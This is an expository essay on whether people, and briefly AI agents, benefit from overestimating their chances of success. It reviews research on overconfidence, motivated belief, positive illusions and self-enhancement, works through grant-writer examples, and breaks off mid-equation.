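# Can an agent gain the motivational benefits of false confidence while keeping accurate beliefs?

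## What false confidence is and how it could raise effort

False confidence is an estimate of one's own ability or chance of success that is higher than the evidence warrants. For example, a grant writer might believe that each of her proposals has a 60% chance of being funded when the true chance is 40%. As a result, she writes more proposals than she otherwise would and wins more grants. Psychologists and economists disagree about whether the extra effort benefits her, and about whether she could have made the same effort while knowing that her chance was 40%.

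The case for letting her keep her mistake goes back at least to 1882, when the American philosopher and psychologist William James argued that it is wise to believe what one desires because the belief helps make it come true. The objection is that people use estimates of their chances to decide where to spend time and money, so a wrong estimate leads them to misspend both. The dispute now extends to AI agents, programs that carry out multi-step tasks on their own, because they too can estimate their chance of success and can give up too early or too late.

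### Three errors under one name

*The Trouble With Overconfidence* (Moore and Healy, 2008) uses a ten-question quiz to separate three mistakes that are all called "overconfidence". A student overestimates his performance if he believes he got five answers right but got only three. He overplaces himself if he believes he came top of the class but half the class beat him. Overprecision is excessive certainty in any belief, including an unflattering one. If a hundred students are each at least 90% sure they scored below five, and twenty of them scored above five, the group was too sure. By Moore and Healy's count, roughly 64% of empirical studies of overconfidence looked at overestimation, 5% at overplacement and 31% at overprecision.

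The grant writer's error is overestimation. She need not think she is better than other grant writers (overplacement) or be too sure of her 60% estimate (overprecision). Overestimation matters most here because her effort depends on what she expects her own work to bring in. Overplacement matters when the prize goes to whoever ranks highest, and overprecision affects how quickly she changes her mind after rejections.

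The three errors don't rise and fall together. Moore and Healy had 82 participants take 18 short quizzes, some easy and some hard. On the hard ones, people scored 0.71 out of ten on average and thought they had scored 1.50. On the easy ones, they scored 8.86 and thought they had scored 8.64. People tend to overestimate their own score on a hard task while believing that others did better, and to underestimate it on an easy task while believing that others did worse. So an experimenter who convinces someone that she is above average has not necessarily raised her estimate of her own chances.

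Moore and Healy explain this pattern without assuming vanity. Suppose a student expects to score five on a quiz, scores one, and has only a rough sense of how she did. Because that sense is unreliable, she should give some weight to her earlier expectation. If she gives a quarter of the weight to that expectation and three quarters to an impression that happens to be right, she estimates a score of two. She has overestimated by one point through sensible reasoning from poor information. The same reasoning after an easy quiz produces an underestimate.

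That is ordinary error. In motivated error, the person holds or states the wrong estimate because doing so is wanted or rewarded. Bénabou and Tirole (2016), in *Mindful Economics*, describe beliefs, such as confidence in one's abilities, that serve a person's psychological and practical needs. Bénabou (2021), in *Beliefs and Misbeliefs*, characterises motivated beliefs as resistant to evidence but responsive to costs, benefits and stakes. A fixed bias should stay much the same whatever the stakes. The size of an overestimate therefore reveals little about its cause. Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, found AI agents that predict 77% success but succeed on only 22% of tasks. That error is very large, but it could still be ordinary error.

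### How to tell that an estimate is too high

One proposal cannot show whether 60% was too high, since a proposal with a 40% chance wins fairly often. Judging the forecasts takes a run of tasks, checked for both calibration and discrimination. Calibration means that the stated probabilities match how often the events happen, so about 70% of the tasks given a 70% chance should succeed. Discrimination means giving higher probabilities to the tasks that succeed than to the tasks that fail. Researchers often measure it by AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers* (Dimitriadis, Gneiting and colleagues, 2023) explains AUROC as the probability that a randomly chosen success received a higher forecast than a randomly chosen failure. Ties count as half, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

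The Brier score reflects both. For each task, it is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which is 1 for success and 0 for failure. Lower scores are better. Suppose someone attempts ten tasks and succeeds at four. Here are four sets of forecasts she might have made.

| Stated chance of success | Calibrated? | AUROC | Mean Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% for all ten tasks | Yes | 0.50 | 0.24 |
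| 60% for all ten tasks | No | 0.50 | 0.28 |
| 60% for five tasks, of which three succeed; 20% for the other five, of which one succeeds | Yes | 0.71 | 0.20 |
| 80% for that first five; 40% for the other five | No | 0.71 | 0.24 |

Forecasting 40% every time is perfectly calibrated but nearly useless, because it doesn't show which tasks to attempt. Adding 20 points to every forecast worsens the Brier score by 0.04, whether or not the forecaster could tell good tasks from bad, and does not change AUROC. The first and last rows have the same score for different reasons, which is why Dimitriadis and colleagues split the mean score into separate parts for miscalibration, discrimination and the difficulty of the forecasting problem.

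False confidence is a fault of calibration, and a person can have it while still knowing which of her projects are promising. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (Barkan, Black and Sourbut, 2025) reports the same combination in AI. Every model tested on a set of coding tasks overestimated its success rate, but most still ranked the tasks by their chance of success better than random.

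The Brier score is also a proper scoring rule, meaning that a person who wants the best expected score should report what she believes. If she believes that her chance is 40%, reporting 40% gives her an expected penalty of 0.24, while reporting 60% gives her 0.28. This incentive helps distinguish confident belief from confident talk, which are easy to confuse. If a salesman announces 60% but privately expects 40%, we should not attribute his effort to a false belief. Moore and Healy paid their participants using a proper scoring rule, which gave them a reason to report honestly but could not ensure that their honest estimates were correct.

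### Why a higher estimate should mean more effort

Persistence, or how long an agent keeps working at a task, is separate from performance, or how well it does the task. Tenney, Logg and Moore (2015), in *(Too) Optimistic About Optimism*, measured both by having people search crowded pictures for a hidden character and recording how many minutes they spent and how many times they found him. They also cite a 1990 experiment by Bouffard-Bouchard, which gave 64 undergraduates altered feedback about how they compared with their peers on a verbal task. The feedback changed their self-efficacy, the psychologist Albert Bandura's term for a person's belief that they can carry out a given task. It also changed how many problems they completed, but not how many they got right.

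Economists usually start from a model in which effort does pay. Chen and Schildberg-Hörisch (2018), in *Looking at the Bright Side*, set out a simple version before testing it in a laboratory. An agent with ability p chooses a level of effort e to maximise

U(e, p) = r·Q(e, p) − L(e)

Here Q is output, r is the reward for each unit of output, and L is the burden of the effort in time and fatigue. She adds effort until the reward from a further unit of effort would no longer exceed the added burden. The argument depends on the assumption that ability and effort are complements, meaning that an hour's work yields more for an able person than for a less able one. Someone who believes that her ability is higher therefore expects more from every hour, with no change in the burden, so she works longer. Her belief changes how much effort she chooses, but what that effort produces still depends on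 her actual ability.

Suppose the grant writer's output is p times her effort e, her reward is 1 per unit of output, and her effort reduces her payoff by e²/2. Another unit of effort brings in p and takes away e, so she stops where e equals her belief about p. Her true p is 0.4 throughout.

| Believed p | Effort | Output | Payoff she expects | Payoff she gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.16 | 0.08 | 0.08 |
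| 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.18 | 0.10 | 0.079 |
| 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.24 | 0.18 | 0.06 |
| 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.32 | 0.32 | 0 |

If one unit of effort is ten proposals, the accurate grant writer sends out four and can expect 1.6 grants. The falsely confident one sends out six and can expect 2.4. Her expected output is half again as high, but she is a quarter worse off, because the fifth and sixth proposals together add an expected 0.8 grants and take effort that she values at one grant.

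So even where false confidence raises output, that does not show that it benefits the person who has it. It may well benefit someone else, such as an employer who collects the grants without writing the proposals and would like her to go on believing 60%. Chen and Schildberg-Hörisch likewise conclude that a firm could withhold accurate feedback from an overconfident employee to keep her effort up.

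The table also gives some support to false confidence, because small errors do little harm. In this model, an error of size b lowers the agent's payoff by b²/2. Believing 45% instead of 40% raises her output by an eighth and reduces her payoff by less than 2%. If the belief had even a modest benefit of some other kind, a slight overestimate could be worth having, though a large one might still be ruinous.

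But the model makes false confidence look better than it is by assuming that she will do the work. Suppose she could take another job worth 0.10 to her. With an accurate belief, she expects 0.08 from grant writing and takes the other job. With a belief of 0.6, she expects 0.18, turns the job down, and ends up with 0.06. Turning it down doubles her loss from false confidence, from 0.02 to 0.04. Any defence of false confidence has to account for how it affects which tasks people choose, as well as how hard they work at them.

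Confidence can also reduce effort. Chen and Schildberg-Hörisch point to satisficing, an idea from the economist Herbert Simon, in which some people aim to reach a target and then stop. Cab drivers seem to do this when they go home after earning a certain sum for the day. Suppose the grant writer wants an average of 1.6 grants and must decide in advance how many proposals to write. If she correctly believes that each has a 40% chance of success, she plans four. If she falsely believes the chance is 60%, she plans fewer than three and can expect about 1.1 grants. Pass-fail rewards can have the same effect even on someone trying to do as well as possible, because a student who feels sure of passing gains little from another evening's revision. Bénabou and Tirole (2002), in *Self-Confidence and Personal Motivation*, call this "coasting" and treat it as a case where ability substitutes for effort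 instead of adding to its value.

### What else would have to be true

In the basic model, the agent does best by holding the true belief. Anyone who thinks false confidence benefits the person who has it must therefore add something to the model, and economists have proposed four additions.

One way false confidence could raise effort is by countering weak willpower. Bénabou and Tirole consider a person who gives too much weight to the present when it is time to work, so she quits sooner than she would have wanted beforehand. Overestimating her chances of success can offset the temptation to quit.

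Confidence may also affect skill directly. *Confidence-Enhanced Performance* (Compte and Postlewaite, 2001) starts from evidence that emotions, including fear of failure, affect performance. On this account, a more confident grant writer might write better proposals, which would raise her true chance of success above 40%.

A third possibility is that false confidence affects other people. A person who believes in her own ability may find it easier to convince a funder of it, or her extra effort may lead a colleague to work harder. *The role of self-confidence in teamwork* (Bruhin, Petros and colleagues, 2024) models the second mechanism for two partners who split their revenue equally. In the model, the direct effect of a player's bias on her own payoff is always negative, as it is for the grant writer. She can gain overall only if her bias is small and her partner responds by working harder.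 The paper tests this by giving people easy or hard quizzes to shift their confidence. Those who took the easy quiz put in 21.1% more effort, but there was no sign that partners worked harder in response to a teammate's bias. That counts against this route to a private benefit, at least between strangers in a laboratory. The partner still gains, because she shares the extra revenue without doing any of the extra work.

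The last candidate is pleasure in the belief itself. People like to think well of themselves, and if believing her chance is 60% adds more to the grant writer's happiness than the 0.02 she loses, she is better off overall even though she works too hard.

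## The view that the benefit depends on believing the falsehood

Psychologists defended false confidence before economists modelled it. For much of the twentieth century, most theories of mental health included accurate self-knowledge among the signs of a healthy mind. Taylor and Brown (1988), in *Illusion and Well-Being*, argued instead that most healthy people are consistently wrong about themselves, and that their mistakes help them. On this view, the benefit comes from the false belief itself, so correcting the belief would remove the benefit.

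### Positive illusions

Taylor and Brown describe three such mistakes, which they call positive illusions. People hold inflated views of themselves (much of the evidence comes from surveys in which most people rate themselves above average). They exaggerate their control over events, and feel more control over dice they throw themselves than over dice someone else throws. They are also unrealistically optimistic about their own futures. Taylor and Brown preferred the word "illusion" to "error" because an error may be brief, whereas these beliefs last and nearly always flatter the person who holds them. Mildly depressed people and people with low self-esteem tended to have more balanced views, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that accuracy is a sign of mental health.

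Taylor and Brown then set aside accuracy, one of the usual criteria for mental health, and asked whether illusions promoted the others: contentment, care for other people, and productive work. The evidence on contentment is mostly correlational, but they cite one experiment, by MacFarland and Ross, that tested the direction of causation. People who were led to credit a success to themselves or blame a failure on the task felt better afterwards than people who were led to the opposite explanations. The case that illusions promote care for others is less direct. Illusions improve people's mood, and people in a good mood are more willing to help strangers and start conversations.

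The most relevant argument is that people who think highly of their abilities expect to succeed, so they work harder and for longer, which brings more successes. They also judge their results generously, which raises their expectations for the next task. Taylor and Brown cite studies by Diener and Dweck of children who performed equally well but thought differently about the task. Children who felt in control remembered their successes better, and after a failure they looked for ways to overcome it, while hardly seeming to notice that they had failed. Taylor and Brown suggest that illusions lead people to try when their chances are objectively poor, and that although some of these attempts will fail, trying will bring success more often than giving up.

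Much of this evidence, however, compares confident people with unconfident people without checking whose confidence was false, and skilled people are often right to expect success. In one series of studies that Taylor and Brown cite, people with a strong desire for control persisted longer at a hard task, but their aspirations were also more realistic than other people's. So the evidence links effort to confidence but doesn't show whether the false part of the confidence adds anything. Also, "pays off more often" counts successes without subtracting the effort that went into the failures, so the grant writer could win more grants and still be worse off.

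Taylor and Brown recognized that persistence can be wasted, but they left open whether high self-esteem makes this more likely. In some experiments, people with high self-esteem were the most likely to keep working at a problem with no solution. In others, they were the most willing to stop once the experimenter gave them the option.

### A belief that makes up for weak willpower

Anyone who claims that a false belief can do better than a true one has to explain why a person with the true belief would act badly. Bénabou and Tirole's explanation is weak willpower. A week ahead, a person weighs effort and reward properly because both are in the future. When the time comes to work, only the reward is still in the future, and she gives it too little weight.

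Suppose that when the grant writer sits down to write, she counts a future grant at two thirds of its value but her effort in full. Her true chance is still 40%. She previously added effort until it equalled her believed chance of success, but now she stops at two thirds of that chance.

| Believed p | Effort | Long-run payoff |
|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 0.27 | 0.071 |
| 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.078 |
| 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.080 |
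| 0.80 | 0.53 | 0.071 |
| 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.044 |

With an accurate belief, the impatient writer puts in too little effort and gets 0.071 when she could have had 0.080. A belief of 60% raises her effort to exactly what she would have chosen in advance. In this model, the best belief is the true chance divided by the weight she puts on the future, which is 0.4 ÷ ⅔ = 0.6. This overestimate gives her the best available result, although it reduced the patient writer's payoff by a quarter. At 80%, she works so much too hard that she does no better than with an accurate belief, and above that she does worse. Bénabou and Tirole note that this fits a common view in psychology that a moderate amount of illusion is best.

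The long-run payoff is the one she would have calculated beforehand, so the argument depends on treating her earlier judgment as correct. That seems reasonable for someone who regrets procrastinating, but less obviously so for someone who, with the work in front of her, decides she would rather spend the afternoon with her children.

If this account is right, a person worried about coasting has a reason to underrate herself. A student, for example, might put her good grades down to luck so that she keeps revising. Bénabou and Tirole suggest using this prediction to distinguish their theory from the simpler idea that people enjoy thinking well of themselves, since that enjoyment should persist even when confidence makes them lazy.

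The claim that confidence raises effort also needs evidence. Barron and Gravert (2020), in *Confidence and career choices*, gave groups of ten people either an easy or a hard version of an intelligence test. People who took the easy version became more confident that they were in the top half of their group. Everyone then worked through ten rounds of a dull task that required effort but little ability. In every round after the first, they chose between a guaranteed rate of pay and a higher rate that paid only those whose test score was in the top half. The more confident people chose the risky rate more often but did not work harder. Among people in the bottom half, the extra confidence cut average earnings by about 40%. The experiment therefore found the harm that the model predicts from overconfidence but not the benefit, although most participants were already working hard, which left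 little room for effort to rise, and had little chance to procrastinate in a short laboratory session.

### Forgetting bad news, and knowing that one forgets it

The table shows that the grant writer would be better off believing 60%, but she can't simply decide to believe it. Bénabou and Tirole argue that she can influence what she remembers. She can reread the praise, avoid reminders of the criticism, or look for reasons to think the critic incompetent. They model this as a game between a person's earlier and later selves. The earlier self receives the news and can make it easier or harder to recall. The later self decides how hard to work based on what she remembers. Because the earlier self expects the later one to work too little, she has a reason to make bad news harder to recall.

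But if the later self knows that she tends to forget bad reviews, then remembering none is only weak evidence that there weren't any. Suppose that half of all grant writers have a 40% chance of success and half have an 80% chance, and that only the weaker half receive a discouraging review. A writer who always forgets such reviews will remember none, whichever half she belongs to. If she knows that she forgets them, she can't infer from her memory which half she is in, and she should estimate her chance at 60%, the average of the two.

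If she is one of the weaker writers, forgetting helps her, since she believes 60% instead of 40% and her payoff is 0.080 instead of 0.071. If she is one of the stronger writers, it hurts her, because she no longer trusts her own good record. She believes 60% instead of 80%, and her payoff is 0.240 instead of 0.284. Averaged over the two cases, a writer who remembers gets 0.178 and a writer who forgets gets 0.160. Bénabou and Tirole compare her to a ruler whose courtiers are afraid to report bad news, and who therefore can't be reassured by good news.

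She might still forget the bad review, because once it has arrived, forgetting it improves her payoff from then on, even if her later self has learned to be sceptical. So a person can be stuck with a habit of denial that makes her worse off on average, because when the news is good, she can't quite believe it.

Forgetting can also help. Suppose an application is all or nothing, takes effort worth 0.3, and wins a grant worth 1. A writer counts the grant at two thirds of its value, so she applies only if she believes her chance is above 45%. If every writer faces the facts, the weaker ones don't apply, although their 40% chance would have justified the effort. The stronger ones gain 0.5, and the average gain is 0.25. If every writer forgets, they all believe their chance is 60% and apply, and the average gain is 0.30. The stronger writers' self-doubt does no harm because they still apply at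 60%. But if the weaker writers' true chance were 20%, writers who forgot would all believe their chance was 50% and apply, and the average gain would be 0.20, compared with 0.25 for facing the facts. Filtering helps when willpower is weak, when the discounted confidence that remains is usually enough to get people working, and when those who work only because of it have a decent chance of success.

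In these examples the forgetful writers are well calibrated as a group, because they all estimate 60% and on average they are right. But they have lost discrimination, since the strong and the weak now give the same forecast. Most of them can still be overconfident. If four fifths of writers were weak, everyone would estimate 48%, which would be 8 points too high for the weak writers and 32 points too low for the strong ones. Each weak writer's estimate is too high given the review she received, but correct given what she remembers and knows about her memory. In the strict version of the model, then, the motivation comes from writers not knowing whether they are strong or weak, and a whole population cannot raise its average belief above the truth.

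To do that, people have to be at least partly naive about their own filtering. Bénabou and Tirole allow for such naivety in an extension of their model. If the later self fully trusted her memories, self-deception would be easy and always beneficial. They consider such complete trust implausible, because someone who habitually avoids bad news will probably notice that she does.

### Confidence that improves the work itself

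In Compte and Postlewaite's model, confidence affects how well a person does a task, so false confidence can help even someone with no weakness of will. Someone afraid of failing may shake, breathe badly or lose concentration, usually on the occasions that matter most. Their main example is a lawyer who decides which cases to take. His chance of winning depends partly on how successful he remembers being. When he loses, he sometimes blames unusual circumstances, such as a hostile jury, and leaves the case out when he thinks about his record. He therefore remembers a higher success rate than he actually had, feels more assured in court, and wins more often.

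The same thing might happen to a grant writer with perfect willpower. Suppose her true chance of winning a grant is 30% plus a quarter of the chance she believes she has. (The quarter is illustrative, since Compte and Postlewaite do not estimate the size of the effect.) If she remembers every result, her belief and her success rate both settle at 40%. If she instead dismisses five of every eleven rejections as flukes, she ends up winning 45 of every 100 proposals but remembering only 30 of the 55 she lost, so she believes her success rate is 45 out of 75, or 60%.

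Her belief is still 15 points too high, and she still writes too many proposals. But her payoff is now 0.090, compared with 0.080 if she had remembered accurately. Without the effect on her performance, the same belief would have left her with 0.060.

Raising her belief from 40% by an amount b changes her payoff by b/10 − b²/4. The gain comes from better work and grows in proportion to b. The loss comes from writing too many proposals, and it is tiny when b is small because the extra proposals were nearly worth writing. Compte and Postlewaite prove more generally that if confidence improves performance at all, some overconfidence is better than none in the long run. In this example, the best belief is 60%, and any belief above 80% is worse than an accurate one.

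A proof of this kind doesn't establish how large the best error is. If confidence has only a slight effect on performance, the best overestimate is also slight and may be too small to matter. Compte and Postlewaite's evidence for the effect is indirect. They cite an experiment by Steele and Aronson in which Black students did worse on difficult verbal questions when the experimenters presented them as a measure of ability. Fear of confirming a stereotype may well impair performance, but it doesn't follow that someone who isn't afraid would do better still by overestimating herself. Compte and Postlewaite acknowledge that only about half of the studies they review support their specific assumption. The rest concern general mood, which experimenters changed with, for example, clips of a football victory or an execution.

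*A Test of Confidence Enhanced Performance* examines a different implication of the theory by comparing American college debaters' predictions with the results of their rounds. According to the theory, a debater's forecasts should become more precise with experience, but her average bias need not shrink, because the bias is useful. The study reports support for the theory. This helps answer the objection that experience would soon eliminate overconfidence. It is weaker evidence that overconfidence helps debaters win, since a harmless habit of optimism could last just as long.

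### Persuading other people and winning contests

A person who works alone gains from false confidence only through her own effort or skill. The biologist Robert Trivers proposed a benefit that comes through other people. Liars give themselves away, so the best way to convince someone of a falsehood may be to believe it. Von Hippel and Trivers (2011), in *The evolution and psychology of self-deception*, argue that self-deception evolved to help people deceive others, because a person who believes what she is saying shows none of the signs of conscious deceit. They add that self-deception spares her the mental work of keeping the truth and the lie apart.

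Schwardmann and van der Weele (2019), in *Deception and Self-Deception*, tested whether people become more confident when they have someone to persuade, and whether that confidence helps them persuade. They gave 288 people in Munich a ten-minute reasoning test in anonymous groups of four. They told half the participants, the contestants, that they could later earn €15 by convincing interviewers that they had done well. The other half knew nothing about the interviews. Everyone then privately estimated the chance that they were among the top two in their group, under a payment scheme that rewarded honest estimates.

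Since two people in every four are in the top two, the average estimate should have been 50%. The uninformed group averaged 57.8% and the contestants 62.0%. That difference is barely statistically significant, and it loses significance without one unusually pessimistic person in the uninformed group. But the researchers repeated this part with 400 new participants and found a larger gap, 60.8% against 54.4%. They also looked for evidence of other explanations, such as a wish to feel less guilty about lying or to appear consistent to the experimenter, and found none. Soldà, Ke and colleagues (2020) also found that people overestimate their performance more when they expect to persuade someone. When participants could look for information about their performance, they searched in ways that made good news more likely.

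To test whether confidence persuades, Schwardmann and van der Weele raised it at random by showing each contestant a coloured ball before the interviews. The ball was black 15 times out of 20 for people in the top two, and 5 times out of 20 for everyone else. Black was therefore good news, but chance determined which colour people with the same result saw. The uninformed group then interviewed the contestants in short face-to-face rounds. Each contestant said only one sentence, stating his or her chance of being in the top two. The interviewers then gave their own estimates and could earn money for accuracy. Among contestants with the same true result, those who had seen a black ball received ratings 5.7 points higher. The researchers calculate that each extra percentage point of private confidence raised the rating by about a third of a point.

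Together, the two results imply a small benefit. The prospect of persuading someone raised confidence by 4 to 6 points, and each point raised the interviewer's rating by a third of a point, so the total gain would be between one and two points out of a hundred. The contestants competed for a fixed prize, so even a small advantage could decide who won, but they faced hardly any decisions in which overconfidence could hurt them. A contestant who became more confident after seeing a black ball was responding sensibly to evidence, so the interviews measured the effect of confidence in general, whether or not it was warranted. Interviewers probably can't tell warranted confidence from unwarranted, in which case false confidence would work as well, but that is an inference.

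Confidence may help in a contest even when it persuades nobody. Barron and Gravert list a 2011 model by Johnson and Fowler among the arguments that overconfidence is adaptive. In the model, two animals want the same resource. If only one claims it, that animal gets it without a fight. If both claim it, they fight, the fight harms both, and the stronger one wins. Each animal claims the resource if it believes it is stronger, but neither can judge its rival accurately.

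Suppose that the resource is worth 2 and a fight does 1 unit of harm to each animal. An animal has a 50% chance that its rival will back off, and a 40% chance of winning if the rival doesn't. Half the time it gets 2 without a fight. The other half, it fights for an expected gain of 0.8 and suffers 1 unit of harm. An animal that correctly believes itself the weaker will walk away with nothing, while an overconfident one will claim the resource and gain 0.9 on average. If the resource were worth only 0.5, claiming it would lose 0.15 on average, and the accurate animal would do better. Overconfidence does better when the resource is valuable compared with the harm from fighting and the animals are uncertain about each other. Johnson and Fowler find that in those conditions evolution tends to make the whole population overconfident, and accurate self-assessment survives only in a limited range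 of cases. But evolution favours whatever leaves more offspring, and an animal can reproduce successfully while getting into many fights that it would have been happier to avoid.

### Whether the belief has to be sincere

All these arguments require the person to act on the inflated belief, and she will stop doing so if she realizes it is inflated. They differ in how well they show that only a sincere belief would produce the benefit.

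Taylor and Brown argue that people do believe their flattering self-descriptions. People rate themselves at least as highly in private as in public, answer too quickly to be composing a lie, and act on what they say. Taylor and Brown also argue that these beliefs survive because friends soften their criticism and people doubt the competence of critics who don't. When people do get bad news, such as a failed exam, the damage to their self-image often fades over the following weeks. This evidence makes it plausible that people sincerely hold illusions and that these often go uncorrected. It doesn't establish that the benefits depend on believing the illusions, because none of it compares people who hold an illusion with people who have the same drive and know the truth.

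Bénabou and Tirole come closest to deriving the point. In their model, scrutiny weakens the false belief by an amount determined by how often the person forgets and how well she knows that she forgets. The derivation assumes that people reason correctly about their own memories, but real people may be easier to fool.

Compte and Postlewaite assume that the person doesn't know about her bias. They defend the assumption with the example of someone who sets his watch fast so as not to be late. The trick soon fails, because he keeps seeing the true time on other clocks and learns to subtract the difference. A speaker whose talk meets with silence has no comparable check, and can decide that the audience was tired. Compte and Postlewaite concede that in their main model, the rosy memory of past successes improves performance, and the inflated forecast is only a harmful side effect. If the grant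 writer could keep the assurance of someone who believes 60% but choose her workload by her true chance of 45%, her payoff would rise from 0.090 to 0.101. They agree that this would be better, but doubt that people can fully manage it, because correcting the forecast would mean recalling the failures, which would bring back the nerves. That is plausible, but they give no evidence for it.

Schwardmann and van der Weele's interviews come closest to a direct test, because contestants' private beliefs could differ from their public claims. With the announced number held constant, each percentage point of private confidence still raised ratings by 0.29 points, compared with 0.32 without that control. A contestant who announced 80% but believed 50% would therefore be expected to get lower ratings than one who announced 80% and believed it. Interviewers seem to have responded to something besides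 the number, perhaps voice or expression. The evidence is not conclusive, since contestants chose which number to announce. The researchers had also trained some interviewers to spot lies, which should have made sincerity more valuable. Private confidence had no detectable benefit in those sessions, but too few contestants happened to see a ball of the wrong colour for that result to be informative.

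Johnson and Fowler's model assumes the link between belief and action. Animals claim a resource only when they believe they are stronger, so a weaker animal claims only if it holds a false belief. Its rival never sees how confident it is, so sincerity has no effect on the rival. An animal that could work out that claiming was worth 0.9 would claim while knowing that it would probably lose a fight. Critics therefore reply that biased action does not need biased belief.

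## The view that false confidence brings little benefit

Confident people tend to say they are happier and more satisfied with their lives. Some psychologists think this link mostly reflects how researchers measure confidence and happiness, and that false confidence itself does little good. If they are right, someone who corrected her inflated beliefs would lose little and would avoid the mistakes that come from acting on them.

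### The dispute of 1994

Colvin and Block (1994), in *Do Positive Illusions Foster Mental-Health*, reexamined the evidence for each of the three positive illusions, along with newer studies, and concluded that nobody had proved that they foster mental health. They objected, among other things, that many of the supposed illusions might be true. Students at elite universities, for example, may be right to think they are better than most people. People also choose what to compare themselves on, so a careful driver and a fast one can each have grounds for thinking himself the better driver.

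Taylor and Brown (1994), in *Positive Illusions and Well-Being Revisited*, replied that students also rate themselves above other students at their own university, and patients rate themselves above others with the same disease. They argued that most people cannot be better than others, and they regarded choosing flattering comparisons as one way people maintain their illusions.

Most people can have good reason to think that they are above average. Suppose that half of all drivers are safe, with a 5% chance of an accident in their first year, and half are risky, with a 20% chance. After a year, 87.5% of drivers have had no accident, and each of them can correctly calculate a 54% chance of being one of the safe ones. They therefore believe, on sound evidence, that they are probably in the better half. So a survey in which most people rate themselves above average doesn't show how many of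 them are deluded.

Taylor and Brown also had evidence of an illusion that is harder to dismiss. In a 1992 study by Taylor and others, men who knew they had HIV were more optimistic about avoiding AIDS than men who knew they did not have it. As a group, the infected men were surely wrong. The more optimistic among them coped more actively and took better care of their health. But some of these men may have been optimistic because they were healthier, which would partly justify their optimism.

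The exchange narrowed the disagreement. Taylor and Brown accepted that studies conflict on whether depressed people see themselves more accurately, but said their theory didn't depend on the answer. They defended only mild illusions and denied claiming that illusions are necessary for mental health. Block and Colvin (1994), in a rejoinder also called *Positive Illusions and Well-Being Revisited*, wrote that the two interpretations could not be reconciled and urged readers to draw their own conclusions.

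### Two ways to find a benefit that isn't there

Later researchers mostly use "self-enhancement" to mean the tendency to hold unrealistically positive views of oneself. The simplest way to measure it is to ask people how they compare with the average person. This method can wrongly count people as self-enhancing when they really are above average, as in the following invented example, where three people rate their own reasoning and then take a test.

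| | Self-rating (percentile) | Test result (percentile) | Self-rating minus average (50) | Self-rating minus test result | Life satisfaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 80 | 80 | +30 | 0 | 8 |
| Ben | 65 | 45 | +15 | +20 | 6 |
| Cara | 50 | 30 | 0 | +20 | 5 |

Ana is the most satisfied of the three and the only one whose self-rating is accurate. She may be satisfied because her ability has brought her a good job. Without the test, she would look like the biggest self-enhancer, and self-enhancement would seem to make people happy.

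A test of ability solves that problem but doesn't remove what psychologists call shared method variance. Some people choose high numbers on every questionnaire and others choose low ones, so if the same person rates both her ability and her happiness, this habit raises or lowers both ratings.

Suppose that real ability is unrelated to real happiness, and that a general habit of giving generous ratings accounts for a fifth of the variation in both self-rated ability and reported happiness. The two ratings will then have a correlation of .20, on a scale where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. If real ability accounts for half of the variation in self-rated ability, testing people's ability and removing its influence will raise the correlation to .28, because the rating habit accounts for a larger share of the variation that remains. To rule out both real ability and the rating habit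 as explanations, researchers need outside measures of ability and well-being.

### What the larger studies found

The most thorough review, *Self-Enhancement and Psychological Adjustment* (Dufner, Gebauer and colleagues, 2018), combined 299 samples totalling 126,916 people. Its main results all showed a positive relationship between self-enhancement and well-being, which includes life satisfaction, mood and freedom from depression.

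| How researchers measured well-being and self-enhancement | Size of relation | Studies |
|---|---|---|
| Self-reported well-being, all measures of self-enhancement | .18 | 237 |
| Self-reported well-being, self-views checked against a test or other people's ratings | .20 | 25 |
| Self-reported well-being, self-enhancement measured by self-report alone | .18 | 222 |
| Well-being judged by other people | .12 | 29 |
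| Well-being judged by mental health experts | .25 | 6 |
| Later well-being, controlling for its earlier level | .14 | 10 |

These correlations are small. If scores are normally distributed, a correlation of .18 means that about 56% of people with above-average self-enhancement would also have above-average well-being, compared with 44% of everyone else. With a correlation of .12, the figures would be 54% and 46%.

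Dufner and colleagues point out that the relation is no weaker when researchers check self-views against an outside criterion, and conclude that ability isn't producing it. That answers the worry about people like Ana, but rating habits still affect those 25 studies because participants reported their own well-being. The studies in which other people judged well-being address that problem better, and in them the relation is a third weaker but still present.

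The studies that followed people over time control for how well they were doing at the start, so a steady habit of rating generously can't easily explain why self-enhancers did better later. Causation could still run partly the other way, and Dufner and colleagues cite evidence that happier people go on to become more self-enhancing.

The review also found a measurement error that had biased some studies toward the critics' view. Researchers asked a participant's friends to rate both her ability and her well-being, then subtracted the friends' rating of her ability from her own. A friend who dislikes her will rate her low on both, which makes her look more deluded and less happy. The three studies that did this found a correlation of −.17 between self-enhancement and well-being, while other studies using outside judges found a positive one. Dufner and colleagues conclude that earlier reviews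 were too negative because they relied on studies with this error.

The psychologist Ulrich Schimmack, on his blog Replication Index, argues that even the evidence from outside judges is weak. Many of those studies identified self-enhancers with questionnaires designed to catch people who describe themselves in implausibly favourable terms. Schimmack objects that high scores partly reflect real differences in personality, which friends can also see. He is especially critical of Taylor and colleagues (2003), the best-known study to ask friends about self-enhancers' mental health. Only 55 of its 92 participants had a friend who took part, and the friends' ratings had no significant relation to self-enhancement. But with so few people, the study would usually have missed a correlation as small as .12, so its result provides little evidence for either side.

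Schimmack and Hyunji Kim ran a larger study of 458 students and both of their parents. They treated a person's tendency to rate herself favourably on all the main personality traits at once as a positive illusion, and measured well-being by what all three family members agreed on. Illusions were not significantly related to this shared judgment, but were much more strongly related to people's own reports. This could be because rating habits explain most of the apparent benefit, or because illusions make people feel better in ways their families don't notice. Schimmack grants that the study doesn't prove that illusions bring no benefit.

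Much recent work has the same weakness. *Toward an explanation of cultural differences in subjective well-being* (2024) finds that people who rate their own personalities more favourably are more satisfied with their lives, but the same people supplied both ratings. *On being better than average in values* (2026) cites Dufner and colleagues as evidence that such biases are associated with better health.

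### Does the error itself help?

Even if the benefit is real, it might come from thinking well of oneself, whether or not the favourable view is correct. One way to separate the two is to predict a person's well-being W from her self-view S and her tested ability R:

W = aS + bR

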